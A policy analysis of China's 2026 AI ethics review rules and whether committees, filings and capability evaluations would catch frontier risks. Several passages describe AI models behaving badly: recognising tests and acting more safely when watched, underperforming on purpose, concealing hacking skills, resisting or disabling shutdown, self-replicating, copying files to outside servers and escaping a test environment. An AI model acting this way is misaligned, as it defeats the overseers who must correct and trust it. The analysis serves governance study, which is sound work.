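Suppose the Hangzhou company turns its model into a public chatbot. Its committee puts the project on the re-review list because the model can influence public opinion. The company must also file the service with regulators, for almost the same reason. Article 26 therefore most easily exempts projects under the list entry that is most likely to bring a general-purpose model before outside experts. If the authorities accept that the filing process covers ethics, the chatbot could pass its content tests and reach the public without any outsider having checked whether the model can break into a computer network.

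The timing should make the exemption harder to claim. A listed project needs expert re-review before the work starts, whereas a company files when it is ready to offer a service. Both Han Kun notes describe a filing that is already complete. On that reading, a company developing its first chatbot has no filing to rely on and needs the expert re-review. But Article 26 requires only that the activity be subject to filing, so the company could argue that a future filing is enough. If the authorities agreed, the project would be checked at launch instead of before training.

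A company with an older chatbot on file could also argue that its next model continues the same activity. The standard requires providers to arrange in-house safety assessments after important updates, which could support the idea that a filing remains valid as the model changes. But a new training run may produce abilities that the filed model never had, so treating both models as one activity would defeat the purpose of reviewing research in advance.

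The company does not offer its in-house coding agent to outsiders and has not filed it, so the exemption should not cover it. Filing a chatbot built on the same base model should not change that, although the company might argue that it does if its whole model programme had gone through ethics review as a single project. Even without the exemption, the agent needs expert re-review only if it is on the re-review list, and on the narrow reading of the list it isn't. The company could therefore build both products on one powerful model without expert re-review of either.

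The Shanghai company that publishes the weights of its biology model may have nothing to file either. The standard defines a service provider as someone who offers generative AI through an interactive or programmable interface, and publishing weights for download does not provide such an interface.

### The case for the exemption

Without Article 26, two authorities would examine many of the same chatbots. Each company would prepare a second set of papers and wait up to 30 more days, and the authorities might disagree. Putting one regulator in charge makes it clearer who is responsible if something goes wrong, especially if the second sentence of the 2023 clause still applies. It also leaves the experts more time for projects that no other regulator sees.

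The filing authorities may also have better evidence. According to Bit Wise, they can test the model itself. The expert panel mainly reviews the committee's opinion. It can ask the committee and the developers for explanations, but the rules don't expressly give it access to the model. For harms such as discrimination or false information, a regulator probably learns more from questioning the chatbot than five experts learn from reading about it.

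This argument holds only for the harms that the filing process tests for. The exemption in Article 26 depends on whether the other regulator checks ethics in general, so it can apply even if that regulator never checks for the danger that makes a project worrying. A filing that covers discrimination could therefore exempt a model from ethics review even if its main danger is its skill at hacking.

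The exemption removes a chance for experts to ask about hacking before development begins, though a panel convened over public opinion might not ask about it anyway. Under Article 26, an organisation "may" skip expert re-review, but the article doesn't specify who decides, the company or the authority that would convene the panel. A province worried about a particular model could therefore claim that the decision is its own and ask for the re-review.

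## What reviewers examine, and whether it would reveal a dangerous capability

The ethics committee must review the project whether or not experts re-review it, and it works mainly from documents the applicant wrote. Article 12 of the 2026 AI Measures lists what those documents must contain, and Article 15 lists what reviewers should look for in them.

### What the applicant hands over

According to the Chinese text in 清风物语, the project plan covers the research background and aims, the institutions' credentials, the staff and the funding source. It also describes the algorithms the team intends to use, where its data will come from, how it will test the system, what software or hardware it expects to produce, and who will use the result and in which fields. The risk assessment must come with measures for monitoring and early warning, and plans for controlling risks and handling emergencies.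 The last item is the signed promise to follow the rules on ethics and research integrity.

The testing requirement looks the most useful for frontier AI, but it covers only the methods of testing and evaluation (测试评估方法), not the results. This is partly unavoidable, because the model does not exist yet. But Article 12 also doesn't specify what the tests should measure. The Hangzhou company could meet the requirement by proposing to count how many programming problems its agent solves and how often the code crashes, even if it planned no tests for hacking skills or resistance to shutdown.

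Article 12 does not mention the amount of computing power the developer plans to use. The developer knows this figure before training starts, and it gives a rough idea of how capable the model will be. The article's list of contents ends in 等 ("and so on"), so a committee may request more, and Article 16 allows extra time when an applicant has to supply further material. A committee could ask for the compute budget or the results of hacking tests on the company's previous model, but it would have to think of this itself.

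Even a thorough applicant could miss a dangerous capability. In January 2026 CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, wrote in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* that theory cannot predict which abilities will emerge in a large model, and that developers struggle to control the limits of those abilities through training. If that is right, a company can honestly describe the model it plans to build and end up with a quite different one.

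### The six matters in Article 15

Article 15 lists six matters for reviewers to focus on. The last column of the table is inferred from the article's wording, because it doesn't mention any of the three extreme risks.

| Matter | What reviewers weigh | Where an extreme risk might come up |
|---|---|---|
| Human well-being | Scientific and social value, and whether the benefits justify the risks | Mass harm, if someone has already identified it as a risk |
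| Fairness | How the team selects training data and designs the system, and its safeguards against bias, discrimination and exploitation by algorithms | Hazardous or corrupted training data |
| Controllability and trustworthiness | Robustness, the user's control, monitoring and emergency plans | Loss of control and autonomy risk |
| Transparency and explainability | Disclosure of the system's purpose, logic and potential risks, and technical means of explaining it | A model whose real reasons differ from the ones it gives |
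| Accountability | Logs covering data, algorithms, models and systems, and the qualifications of staff | A record of what an agent did without permission |
| Privacy | Protection of private data during collection, storage and use | Very little |

None of these six criteria comes with a measurement or a pass mark, so Geopolitechs overstates their precision in calling them an "operationalized indicator system". Two committees could examine the same model, reach opposite conclusions and both comply with Article 15.

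The Hangzhou company can describe its agent's benefits in detail, such as hours saved and products launched, but the papers it submits may leave out the worst risk or mention it in one sentence as a remote possibility. A committee that weighs risks against benefits using only those papers will nearly always find the benefits larger.

The logging requirement could help reveal a dangerous capability, because a complete log would show if an agent had given itself a new password or copied files to an outside server. But Article 15 only directs reviewers to check that the developer keeps such logs. An agent that works for days can produce more entries than any committee could read, so someone would have to decide in advance which ones should raise an alarm.

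### The user as the person in control

Of the matters reviewers examine, 可控可信 ("controllable and trustworthy") is the closest to loss of control. Each of its three parts works better for an ordinary product than for a frontier model.

Reviewers first consider whether the system is robust enough to cope with open environments, extreme situations and interference. For example, a warehouse robot should not drop its load because the lights flicker. Robustness also helps with autonomy risk, since a reliable agent makes fewer mistakes when unsupervised. But a robust system keeps working, which can be a problem with a capable agent. If the agent treats an engineer's attempt to stop it as an obstacle to finishing its task, overcoming that attempt would count as robustness to interference. A sensible committee would want to know which interruptions the agent should overcome and which it must obey,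 but the text does not distinguish between them.

Reviewers then consider whether users (使用者) can control, guide and intervene in the system. In Geopolitechs' translation, users control "the basic operation of models and systems", but the Chinese can also mean that users must have the basic functions for controlling a system, such as a way to pause it.

The user is the right person to focus on for a car or a medical device. In catastrophic misuse, however, the user is the source of the danger, so a perfectly obedient model still meets this criterion. With autonomy risk, the user may be absent, like the staff who came back on Monday to find the patient records gone, and those records belonged to a hospital that was never a user.

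The Straits Times reports that China's joint guidelines on agents, issued in May 2026, also say users should keep the final decision over what an agent does on its own. The guidelines require developers to get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, a responsibility that Article 15 leaves vague.

Article 15 does not direct reviewers to consider whether a model might resist correction or hide what it can do. Reviewers can confirm from the documents that a stop button exists and that staff know where it is, but someone has to press it in a test to learn whether the model would leave it working.

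A committee could still demand that test, because the Chinese verb is 保障 ("ensure"), and a control that the system can disable does not ensure anything. This is the better reading, but it helps only if a committee member has already thought that the system might disable the control. It also does little to reveal hidden abilities. A model that conceals its hacking skills from testers may obey its user in every other respect, so a committee could find it fully controllable without discovering those skills.

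The third part, on monitoring and emergency plans, gives reviewers the most discretion. A committee could reject a monitoring plan that didn't include tests for dangerous abilities at set points in training. It could also examine whether the emergency plan would work for the kinds of emergency the model might cause. Switching off a service and notifying customers is a reasonable response to a faulty chatbot, but it wouldn't contain a model that has copied itself to servers the company doesn't control, or the Shanghai company's biology model once people have downloaded the weights.

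### What a capability evaluation adds

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do instead of relying on the applicant's description. The tester picks a hazard, such as breaking into a company's network, and builds a safe imitation of the task. The model gets the tools and time that a real attacker might give it. The tester then compares its performance with that of people or existing models, and with a threshold, ideally one set beforehand.

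The comparison matters because a model that only repeats a textbook adds little danger. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which has tested frontier models since November 2023, includes experts among its comparisons. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models are rapidly overtaking experts, and that performance in some areas doubles every eight months. A committee that reviews a project once a year could miss more than one doubling.

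One test of a Chinese model shows how much depends on interpreting the results correctly. In July 2026 the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 for hacking skills. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes one exercise, an attack on a simulated company network with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at such work.

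Because Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights, the model's comparison with GLM-5.2 matters more than its unremarkable results against the American models. The GLM-5.2 comparison shows what the release would add to the tools anyone can download and modify. Kimi K3 got halfway through the attack on average, but it completed the entire attack in one of its ten attempts. If every attempt had a 10% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Ten attempts are too few to establish the 10% with any confidence, and UK AISI and CAISI point out that the network had no active defenders. Still, a committee told that the model sometimes completes the attack would probably decide differently from one told only that it gets halfway on average.

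The testers also distinguished what a model can do from what its safeguards prevent. They switched off the safeguards on the closed American models to measure the most those models could do, and they found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. An ethics committee needs to know both, because refusals offer some protection while a model stays on the company's servers but much less once the weights are released.

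The assessment in Article 15 sets no threshold above which a model would be too dangerous to release, so someone would still have to set one.

### Chinese thresholds

The 2025 Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for developers by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, sets such lines. A red line marks an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is an early warning that should lead the developer to tighten its safety and security measures. To judge where a model stands relative to these lines, an assessor considers where people will deploy it, who or what might cause harm, and which abilities would make the harm possible.

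The second version of the framework sets specific red lines for cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. These largely match the dangers the scientists at the Beijing dialogue wanted to rule out. Unlike the application papers under Article 12, the framework starts from what a model could do and treats its planned use as one factor among several.

In November 2026 Concordia AI and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu) adapted the framework to models with published weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers of such models should set their warning levels lower. Once a company has published the weights, it can no longer watch for abuse, block users or withdraw the release, so the same ability is more likely to cause harm than in a model the company runs itself. Ordinary users may also weaken the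 safeguards by accident when they train the model further on harmless data.

This reasoning fits the Shanghai biology model well. Article 15 counts giving users more control over a model in its favour, whereas Tse and colleagues treat users' complete control over downloaded weights as a reason for more caution before release. They leave loss of control out of the open-weight guide because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. That judgement could change, since a developer that discovers its model disabling shutdown scripts cannot fix the copies other people hold.

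Z.AI helped write the guide and also sells models the guide covers. Its involvement makes the guide more likely to be practical, but the company also has an interest in where the thresholds are set. A committee that used those thresholds should consider both points.

### What Chinese tests have found

Researchers in China have already produced much of the evidence a committee would need, though mostly for models that developers had already released. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports tests of recent models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, crossed the yellow line for self-replication or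 for deception and scheming.

The laboratory's update in February 2026 covered 13 models available by the end of January, eight of them Chinese. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used hacking puzzles to estimate how much a model could help a human attacker, and 32 more realistic environments to test how far it could get alone. In the puzzles, models quickly solved tasks of low or medium difficulty, but failed at those that needed long planning and rarely recovered from a first mistake. Five months later, Kimi K3 completed the 32-step network attack once. The two tests differ, so they don't measure progress exactly, but a committee that relied on the February findings in July would have underestimated the risk.

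Liu and colleagues found that a model could become dishonest in unrelated areas when only 1–5% of its training data was flawed. Article 15 already directs reviewers to the standards for selecting training data, but as part of assessing fairness. A committee checking for biased data could therefore approve a dataset that makes the model deceptive.

They also studied agents that build up their own memories and tools and pick up unsafe habits as they do. Reminding these agents to behave safely gave only superficial protection. So if the Hangzhou company's plan for controlling risks is only to tell the agent not to exceed its permissions, the committee has good reason to send the plan back.

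Concordia AI runs a platform that tracks models over time. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* summarises the platform's first report, on the third quarter of 2025, which covered four types of risk in models from 15 developers. Over the preceding year, the highest risk index on record rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control.

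The biology results are the most useful to a committee. Four models did better than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On one set of harmful biology questions, only 15% of the models refused more than four-fifths of the questions, and 35% refused fewer than one-fifth. A model could pass the refusal test for filing, which only has to cover politics and discrimination, and still answer most of these biology questions.

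The platform used honesty as an early warning sign for loss of control. Only four models scored above 80 out of 100 on an honesty test, and 30% scored below 50. This measure is indirect, because a model that misreports its beliefs under pressure won't necessarily sabotage a shutdown, but its developer would have less reason to trust its answers about itself.

These figures are more than a year old. Concordia AI reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving but safeguards against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched a new version of the platform in July, so the August indices may not be directly comparable with the older ones.

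An overall score would be a poor substitute for these separate results. *DeepSight* (2026), a set of safety testing tools, compared 14 models on nine frontier risks. Kimi-K2-Thinking had the best overall score but the worst score for manipulation. GLM-4.5-Air came last overall but had the best score for risks from AI research. A committee that saw only the overall ranking would approve the wrong model for some uses. More tests are also becoming available, including *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a frontier-risk benchmark from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Zeng Yi, who signed the Beijing red lines, is one of its authors.

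The most direct precedent for an ethics committee is Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* of 26 November 2026. DeepSeek commissioned the evaluation. Concordia AI designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results, for a fee agreed in advance that did not depend on the outcome. DeepSeek did not review the findings and could not change or veto them. A leading Chinese developer has thus accepted a kind of outside evidence that Article 12 does not require. An ethics committee could ask for a report on the same terms, which the applicant would find much harder to shape than its own risk assessment.

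Chinese evaluations concentrate on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, according to a CAICT comparison summarised by Concordia AI. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that CAICT has since added deception and loss of control to its own benchmark. But the "safety test results" a developer submits to a committee may still come from content tests, so the committee has to be able to tell these from tests for frontier risks.

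### How much a passed test proves

A safety test is better at showing that a model has a dangerous skill than that it lacks one. If a model breaks into a simulated network, it clearly has the skill. If it doesn't, it may lack the skill, but the tester may also have given it poor tools, too little time or badly worded instructions, or the model may have performed worse on purpose.

Casper and colleagues noted that some models now recognise tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), says that this has become more common and that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release. CAICT cites research in which reasoning models and agents with memory behaved more safely when they were being tested. Models also do not always stay inside the test environment, as The Straits Times reported of Kimi K3's British test in August 2026.

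CAICT describes several countermeasures available to testers. They can blur the signs a model could use to tell whether it is in training, under test or in use. They can also hide a test of a dangerous skill inside a routine task, or monitor the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. Each makes deception harder but doesn't rule it out. More generally, CAICT calls the means of identifying and testing AI risks seriously inadequate (严重不足).

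An ethics committee would do better to treat a passed capability test as a reason for less concern, while keeping the precautions that would matter if the test was wrong, than to dismiss such tests as too unreliable. Without them, it would have to fall back on the applicant's forecast, which is even weaker evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did something similar in 2025, releasing models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice trying to make a biological weapon. Under Article 15, a committee could likewise require tight permissions and close monitoring even for an agent with good test results.

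The committee meets before training, so it can only examine test results from the company's earlier models, which give some idea of what the next one will do. To learn more, it has to approve a plan for later testing and rely on the company to report the results.

### Who would judge the evidence

Article 10 requires a committee to include experts in AI technology, applications, ethics and law. This list also ends in 等, so a committee may add a virologist or a specialist in network attacks, but it doesn't have to. A seven-member committee could meet the requirement even if no member had ever designed or run a capability evaluation.

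The experts in AI technology would close some of the gap, but less than one might expect, because someone who builds recommendation systems may not know how to draw out a model's hidden skills. The applications expert could help more. A company that makes only biology models might choose a vaccine researcher, who would recognise a dangerous protocol. But a general-purpose model has no single field of application, so the committee's expert may come from online retail or office software.

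Article 14 requires that the outside advisers a committee invites have no direct interest in the project. They cannot vote, but they can still affect the decision if the members listen. At a meeting of five, approval needs four votes, so an adviser who convinces two members not to approve a project blocks it. The greater difficulty is that the committee must first recognize that it needs advice, and the papers it receives may not make this clear.

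The ban on direct interests could also exclude some of the best-informed people. An evaluator the developer paid to test the model arguably has such an interest, even if the fee did not depend on the results. The developer could submit the evaluator's report, but the committee might have to discuss it without the evaluator or find another specialist to explain it.

Service centres might become better at this than company committees. Article 11 requires them to have full-time staff able to carry out AI ethics reviews, and one centre could review many models a year. Article 5 also lists testing and evaluation among the services the government wants to expand. But Article 6 encourages ethics risk assessments based on the setting in which people use a system (应用场景). A centre that built its tests on this basis could review a hospital chatbot well but would be poorly prepared for a model with no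 particular setting.

Under the simplified procedure, even the four required kinds of expertise may be missing, because Article 20 does not specify the fields of the two reviewers. A lawyer and an ethicist could be the only people to read the Hangzhou company's application. If it mentioned that the agent reached step 17 of 32 in a simulated attack, they would have to judge for themselves whether that result was cause for concern.

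## Who can stop a project, and what happens after approval

Most AI projects in China need approval only from the ethics committee of the organisation that wants to do the work, or from a service centre acting in its place. Outside experts can reject a project only if it involves listed work. The ministries and provinces supervise the committees and investigate violations, but neither set of Measures expressly lets them halt a project that a committee has properly approved, even if they think the committee judged badly.

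### Refusal by the committee

The two-thirds rule in the 2023 Measures covers every review decision, so a committee needs the same majority to refuse a project as to approve it. Suppose five members consider the Hangzhou company's coding agent, and three support it while two oppose it. Neither side has the four votes it needs. The company can't start work and has no refusal to appeal. The committee will probably extend the review or seek changes that would persuade one opponent.

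Attendance can decide the outcome. Two opponents can block the agent at a meeting of five, but they lose if a sixth member comes and supports it, because approval still takes four votes.

Executives cannot lawfully overrule an ethics committee's refusal. The 2023 Measures, in CSET's translation, list starting work without approval and interfering with a review among the violations. But a company has quieter options, such as declining to reappoint a difficult member when their term ends. The Measures limit terms to five years and allow reappointment, and they don't specify who appoints or dismisses members. The company would have to update the committee's entry on the national platform, which would show the departure but not how the member had voted.

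### Refusal by the expert panel

The expert panel reviews listed work only after the committee has provisionally approved it, so the panel can overturn the committee's approvals but not its refusals.

Under Article 24 of the 2026 AI Measures, the committee or service centre then makes the final decision 根据 ("on the basis of") the experts' opinion. This wording leaves some doubt about whether a committee could approve a project that the experts had rejected. It probably could not, because the 2023 Measures make it a violation to carry out listed work that has not passed both the ethics review and the expert re-review. A company that went ahead on its own committee's approval would be breaking the rules, so the experts have a veto in practice.

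The panel's experts can only approve or disapprove an application, whereas a committee can ask for revisions. If the panel wanted the power company's dispatch agent to have one more safeguard, it would have to reject the whole application or approve it and trust the company to add the safeguard later.

The panel has more freedom over what it examines. It reviews whether the committee's opinion is compliant and reasonable, and may review other content it considers necessary, which could include a model's hacking skills. But in judging reasonableness, it must take account of "the actual situation of China's S&T development". An expert worried about foreign competition could cite that phrase to argue for approval.

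### Appeals

Only the applicant can appeal, so a committee member who was outvoted or an engineer who thinks the approved model is dangerous cannot ask for a second decision. Either could report a violation to the authorities, but a poor decision that followed the proper procedure is not obviously a violation.

The body that refused the project also hears the appeal, and it may refuse again. But it must decide within seven working days, which would leave a committee under pressure from its own company little time to get new evidence, such as an outside capability evaluation.

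The rules don't specify how an appeal would work after the experts reject a project. The committee can reconsider its own decision but cannot give the experts' approval, so the company would presumably need another expert re-review.

### The conflict of interest

A company pays for the committee that reviews its projects. Most members can be its employees, because the 2023 Measures require members from outside the organisation but set no minimum share. A lawyer at the Hangzhou company who votes against a training run may be voting against the year's most important product, and will still have to work with its sponsors. Conflict-of-interest rules can require members to recuse themselves, but they can hardly treat employment itself as a conflict, because an in-house committee would then have almost no members left.

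The drafters anticipated the problem. They required companies to protect their committees' independence and let the authorities punish members for favouritism or neglect of duty. Service centres offer a reviewer outside the company. For listed work, the outside experts must also declare any direct interest. Zhou, Sun and Zhou (2024), in *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考*, count the certification of ethics committees among the innovations of the 2023 Measures. Certification could expose a committee that existed only on paper, but the rules encourage certification rather than require it.

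In-house review also has practical advantages. Insiders know the systems, can talk to the engineers and can see confidential code. When a product discriminates against or upsets customers, its maker often suffers too, so an honest committee may protect the company as well as the public.

That argument is much weaker for extreme risks. Most of the harm from an engineered epidemic would fall on people with no connection to the company, whereas refusing the project would hurt the company immediately. The outside panel partly addresses this problem for listed work, but nobody independent has to approve an unlisted frontier model.

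Service centres only partly fill this gap. A company with a capable committee does not have to use a centre, and a company without a committee chooses and commissions one itself. If one centre refused the Shanghai company's biology model, neither set of Measures would expressly stop the company from trying another. The 2023 Measures require applicants to disclose earlier ethics reviews, but Article 12 of the AI rules doesn't repeat this requirement, so the second centre should ask about earlier reviews.

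An independent committee may still lack the knowledge to judge when to refuse a project. Liu Junrong, a medical ethicist at Guangzhou Medical University, told Zhang Fan in *AI与伦理* (2026) that the ability of ethics committees varies greatly between institutions (参差不齐). He advised any committee without a specialist in the relevant field to at least hire an independent consultant. He was talking about medicine, where ethics committees have had much longer to learn than in AI.

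### Stopping work that has begun

Article 17 lets the committee suspend or end an approved project when necessary. The 2023 Measures give the committee this power in follow-up reviews, but when a project lead reports that circumstances have changed, the committee is only to "suggest whether to continue or suspend implementation" and to review the project again if necessary. Article 17 makes no such distinction, so an AI committee should be able to order a halt both in follow-up reviews and after a lead's report.

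Stopping a project could take time, however. Suppose an engineer sees the agent copying files to an outside server on a Saturday night, and the project lead insists it is a harmless error. Two reviewers who shared the engineer's concern could only refer the case to a full meeting, and the rules give the chair no power to suspend the project in the meantime. The emergency procedure is meant for reviewing urgent work in a public crisis, not for stopping a project. The 2023 Measures leave each committee to draft its own charter, so a committee could solve this problem by including a power to suspend projects temporarily.

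For listed work, Article 25 requires both reviews again when there is a major change (重大变化) in the ethical risk, but neither set of Measures defines a major change or makes clear whether work must stop during the new reviews. Without a suspension, the company could keep training or using the changed system for another 60 days. The committee should therefore suspend the work under Article 17 while the new reviews take place.

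Both articles depend on someone noticing the change. A project lead who doesn't test a model's hacking skills cannot report that they have improved, even if acting in good faith.

### Sixty days and a model's release cycle

A listed project may spend 60 days under review. The table gives an idea of how that compares with the pace of development by showing the main language models released in 2025 by DeepSeek, which publishes its models' weights. It leaves out a minor update in September.

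| Model | Release date in 2025 | Days since the previous release listed |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 20 January | – |
| V3-0324 | 24 March | 63 |
| R1-0528 | 28 May | 65 |
| V3.1 | 21 August | 85 |
| V3.2-Exp | 29 September | 39 |
| V3.2 | 1 December | 63 |

The average gap between releases was 63 days, and the two reviews could take about 60. If DeepSeek had needed separate approval for each of the last five models as listed work, the reviews could have taken 300 of the 315 days between the first release and the last. The delay might have been shorter than that, because a company can collect data and prepare software while it waits, and two reviews can overlap. Even so, a requirement for separate approvals would give any developer a strong reason to apply once for a whole model programme.

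A single application would make follow-up review much more important. Suppose a committee had approved such a programme on the day R1 came out. If the programme was listed and the committee used the full six months, the first follow-up would have come on 20 July 2025, after two more releases. If it was unlisted and had a 12-month interval, the first follow-up would have come in January 2026, after all five.

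The committee might still have known about those models, because it can set shorter intervals and the developer has to report changes in risk without waiting for the next review. Several of the releases were also further training of an existing model, which may add little danger. Fixed intervals are the same whether a model gets a small update or a large jump in ability, so a committee that relies on them will sometimes meet unnecessarily and sometimes too late. It would do better to tie follow-up to events such as a new training run, broader permissions or a worrying test result. Article 17 allows this because it sets 12 months as the normal maximum between reviews.

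### Approval before publication

Each of those six releases also let anyone download the model's weights. A committee can end a project only at the organisation doing the work. It can order the Shanghai company to stop developing its biology model and take down the download page, but it has no authority over a laboratory in another country that already has a copy. Nobody could recall the model if officials later decided that approving it was a mistake.

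For an open-weight model, the last useful moment to refuse is therefore just before publication. The rules don't provide for a separate decision at that point. If the original plan includes publication, the committee's initial approval may cover it.

A careful committee could avoid this with the powers it already has. Working beyond the approved scope violates the 2023 Measures, so the committee could approve only the training and require a new application, with test results, before the company publishes the weights. This would work only if the committee had considered publication when it reviewed the original plan.

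A model kept on the company's own servers is easier to withdraw, because the company can switch off the service or restore an earlier version. But a suspension order also comes too late if a thief has taken the weights or the model has already copied itself elsewhere.

### What the government is told

Article 30 requires an organisation to register its committee on the national platform within 30 days of setting it up, and to enter its listed projects there. By 31 March each year, the organisation must also report on the committee's work and the progress of those projects. Service centres must also register and report, and the science ministry shares the information with the other departments concerned.

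This gives officials a reasonable picture of listed projects, although an entry may arrive a month after the company has begun work. An unlisted project gets no entry of its own. If the Hangzhou company's committee approved the coding agent on 5 January 2027, the first routine document that might mention it would be the annual report due on 31 March 2028, nearly 15 months later. The Measures don't require that report to describe individual unlisted projects, so the agent might appear only as part of a total.

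An official could not use this platform to find out which companies were training the most capable models. A registry of committees would still be a useful starting point, because it would show which organisations to ask.

### Penalties

Article 32 sets no fines or bans of its own. It refers violations to four named laws and to "other laws and regulations", and the industry ministry's explainer repeats the list without giving any amounts. Suppose a company trains a model that can help people make weapons, using lawful data, and the model produces no forbidden content. The four laws differ a good deal in how well they fit this case:

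- The Data Security Law governs how organisations handle data. The company handled its data properly, so the law has little to punish.
- The Personal Information Protection Law applies only if the company misused information about people.
- The Cybersecurity Law could apply if the company neglected the security of its network, or if someone used the model to break into other systems. Amendments in force since January 2026 mention AI ethics and risk monitoring, but as tasks for the state, without a matching penalty for developing a dangerous model.
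- The Science and Technology Progress Law fits best. It bans research and development that endangers national security, harms the public interest or people's health, or violates research ethics, whatever data the researchers used.

Under the last of these laws, the authorities can order a company to correct a violation. If a project received public research money or produced illegal income, they can end it and recover that money. In serious cases they can also publicise the violation, impose further penalties under other laws, and temporarily exclude those responsible from state-funded research. These measures would hurt a university laboratory that depends on grants much more than a privately funded company whose model has not yet earned anything, unless the authorities imposed a heavier penalty under another law.

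The authorities would also have to show that the company had done something wrong. Skipping the review, forging documents or exceeding the approved scope would clearly qualify. But a company that described its project honestly, obtained approval and kept to the plan could argue that it had followed the ethics rules, even if the model turned out to be dangerous. The authorities would then have to rely on the ban on endangering national security or the public interest, and explain why it covered a risk the committee had accepted. If the model caused damage, civil or criminal liability might follow, which the 2023 Measures mention as a consequence of violations.

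The organisation has the first responsibility for investigating violations. If the organisation or its leaders are suspected, the case goes to the department above them. A private company may have no such department, in which case the province's science and technology department organises the investigation. The Hangzhou company could therefore answer to one provincial department for its reviews and to another for any violations.

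### What practice shows so far

The industry ministry's pilot programme is the main test of these procedures. According to SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review*, it was to run from 1 June to 30 November 2026, and each participating province was to nominate one or two cities. Provinces had until 20 May to submit their plans, only 11 days after the ministry issued its notice. MLex's *China to start pilot AI-ethics review across key industries in June* (2026) described the programme as requiring companies and research institutions to review their AI activities.

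The pilot was also meant to produce more than five standards, a database of risk cases and new technical tools. Provincial authorities had to set up expert re-review and complete at least three cases, which the ministries would draw on to update the re-review list. Three cases may be enough to test whether the forms and deadlines work. But if all three concerned companion robots or hospital software, the ministries would update the list without any experience of reviewing frontier models.

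The ministry checked progress every month and promised successful regions publicity, policy support and funding. These rewards should encourage cities to set up committees and complete reviews. It is less clear that a city would gain anything from a committee that refused an important local company's project.

Vice-minister Xin Guobin mentioned the city trials at his press conference in August, nearly three months into the pilot, but Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026) names no cities, projects or decisions. 成都商报's longer account of the press conference shows that Xin discussed ethics review as part of governance, and dealt separately with monitoring AI safety risks, sharing information about them and research on aligning AI with human values. A ministry can run both, but an ethics committee will miss warnings from safety monitoring unless someone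 passes them on.

Most of the visible activity concerns companionship and medicine. The social platform Soul App set up an AI ethics and governance committee in June, which 澎湃新闻's *AI生态公司Soul App成立人工智能伦理与治理委员会，推动负责任的创新* (2026) discussed in the context of AI's growing role in young people's social lives. In July, developers released a new version of 一鉴 ("Yijian"), an AI agent that assists with ethics reviews. 每日经济新闻's *伦理审查智能体系统“一鉴”2.0发布* (2026) reports that the system now covers AI projects, with a focus on medical uses. Such a tool might help a small committee notice missing documents, but processing applications faster does not show the committee what a model can do.

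The medical imaging guidance published in August shows that review can become much more specific. 科技日报's *从原则倡导到精细指导，AI医学影像伦理治理迈出关键一步* (2026) explains that developers should check their algorithms' accuracy and repeat their tests across different devices, hospitals and patient groups. A committee can refuse a project that lacks these tests without inventing the requirement itself.

The ministry does not appear to have published a list of the pilot cities or any results by early December 2026. No committee, service centre or expert panel appears to have published a decision to approve or refuse a large AI model. The lack of published decisions is weak evidence about what they have done in private, because the 2023 Measures require organisations to publish their review systems and procedures but not individual decisions, which may contain trade secrets. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether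 developers have submitted any large models for review or, if they have, whether the committees approved them all.

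## Proposed changes to the ethics review system, and the objections to them

The ministries planned to update the re-review list using cases from the pilot programme, so they may soon revise it regardless of their views on frontier AI. The list is also the easiest part of the system to change, so the proposals below start there and become legally harder, ending with a power for outside experts to block a project. Chinese institutions have called for or begun work on parts of some of these proposals. Adding frontier models to the list and giving experts a veto are inferences from the rules, since no scholar or official appears to have proposed either.

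### A frontier entry on the re-review list

Under Article 21 of the 2026 AI Measures, as printed in 清风物语, the two lead ministries draw up the list with other departments and adjust it 根据工作需要 ("according to the needs of the work"). They do not need a new law to do this, and the article does not require them to consult the public.

A new entry would do more than bring in outside experts. Listed projects also need follow-up reviews every six months and an entry on the national platform, so officials would learn that a frontier project exists. An entry might read as follows:

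> Development of a general-purpose AI model whose developer plans to use 10²⁵ or more computing operations across all stages of training; and development of any AI model or agent that tests show, or its developer reasonably expects, can substantially help people make weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or copy itself or evade human control without permission. This entry does not cover adaptations of a model that has already passed expert re-review if they add none of these abilities and weaken no safeguards.

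The abilities come from the Beijing red lines. The compute threshold is the one the European Union's 2024 AI Act uses as a sign that a general-purpose model may pose systemic risk, and Chinese ministries might well choose another. A developer can estimate its model's training compute in advance by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) it will learn from, then by six.

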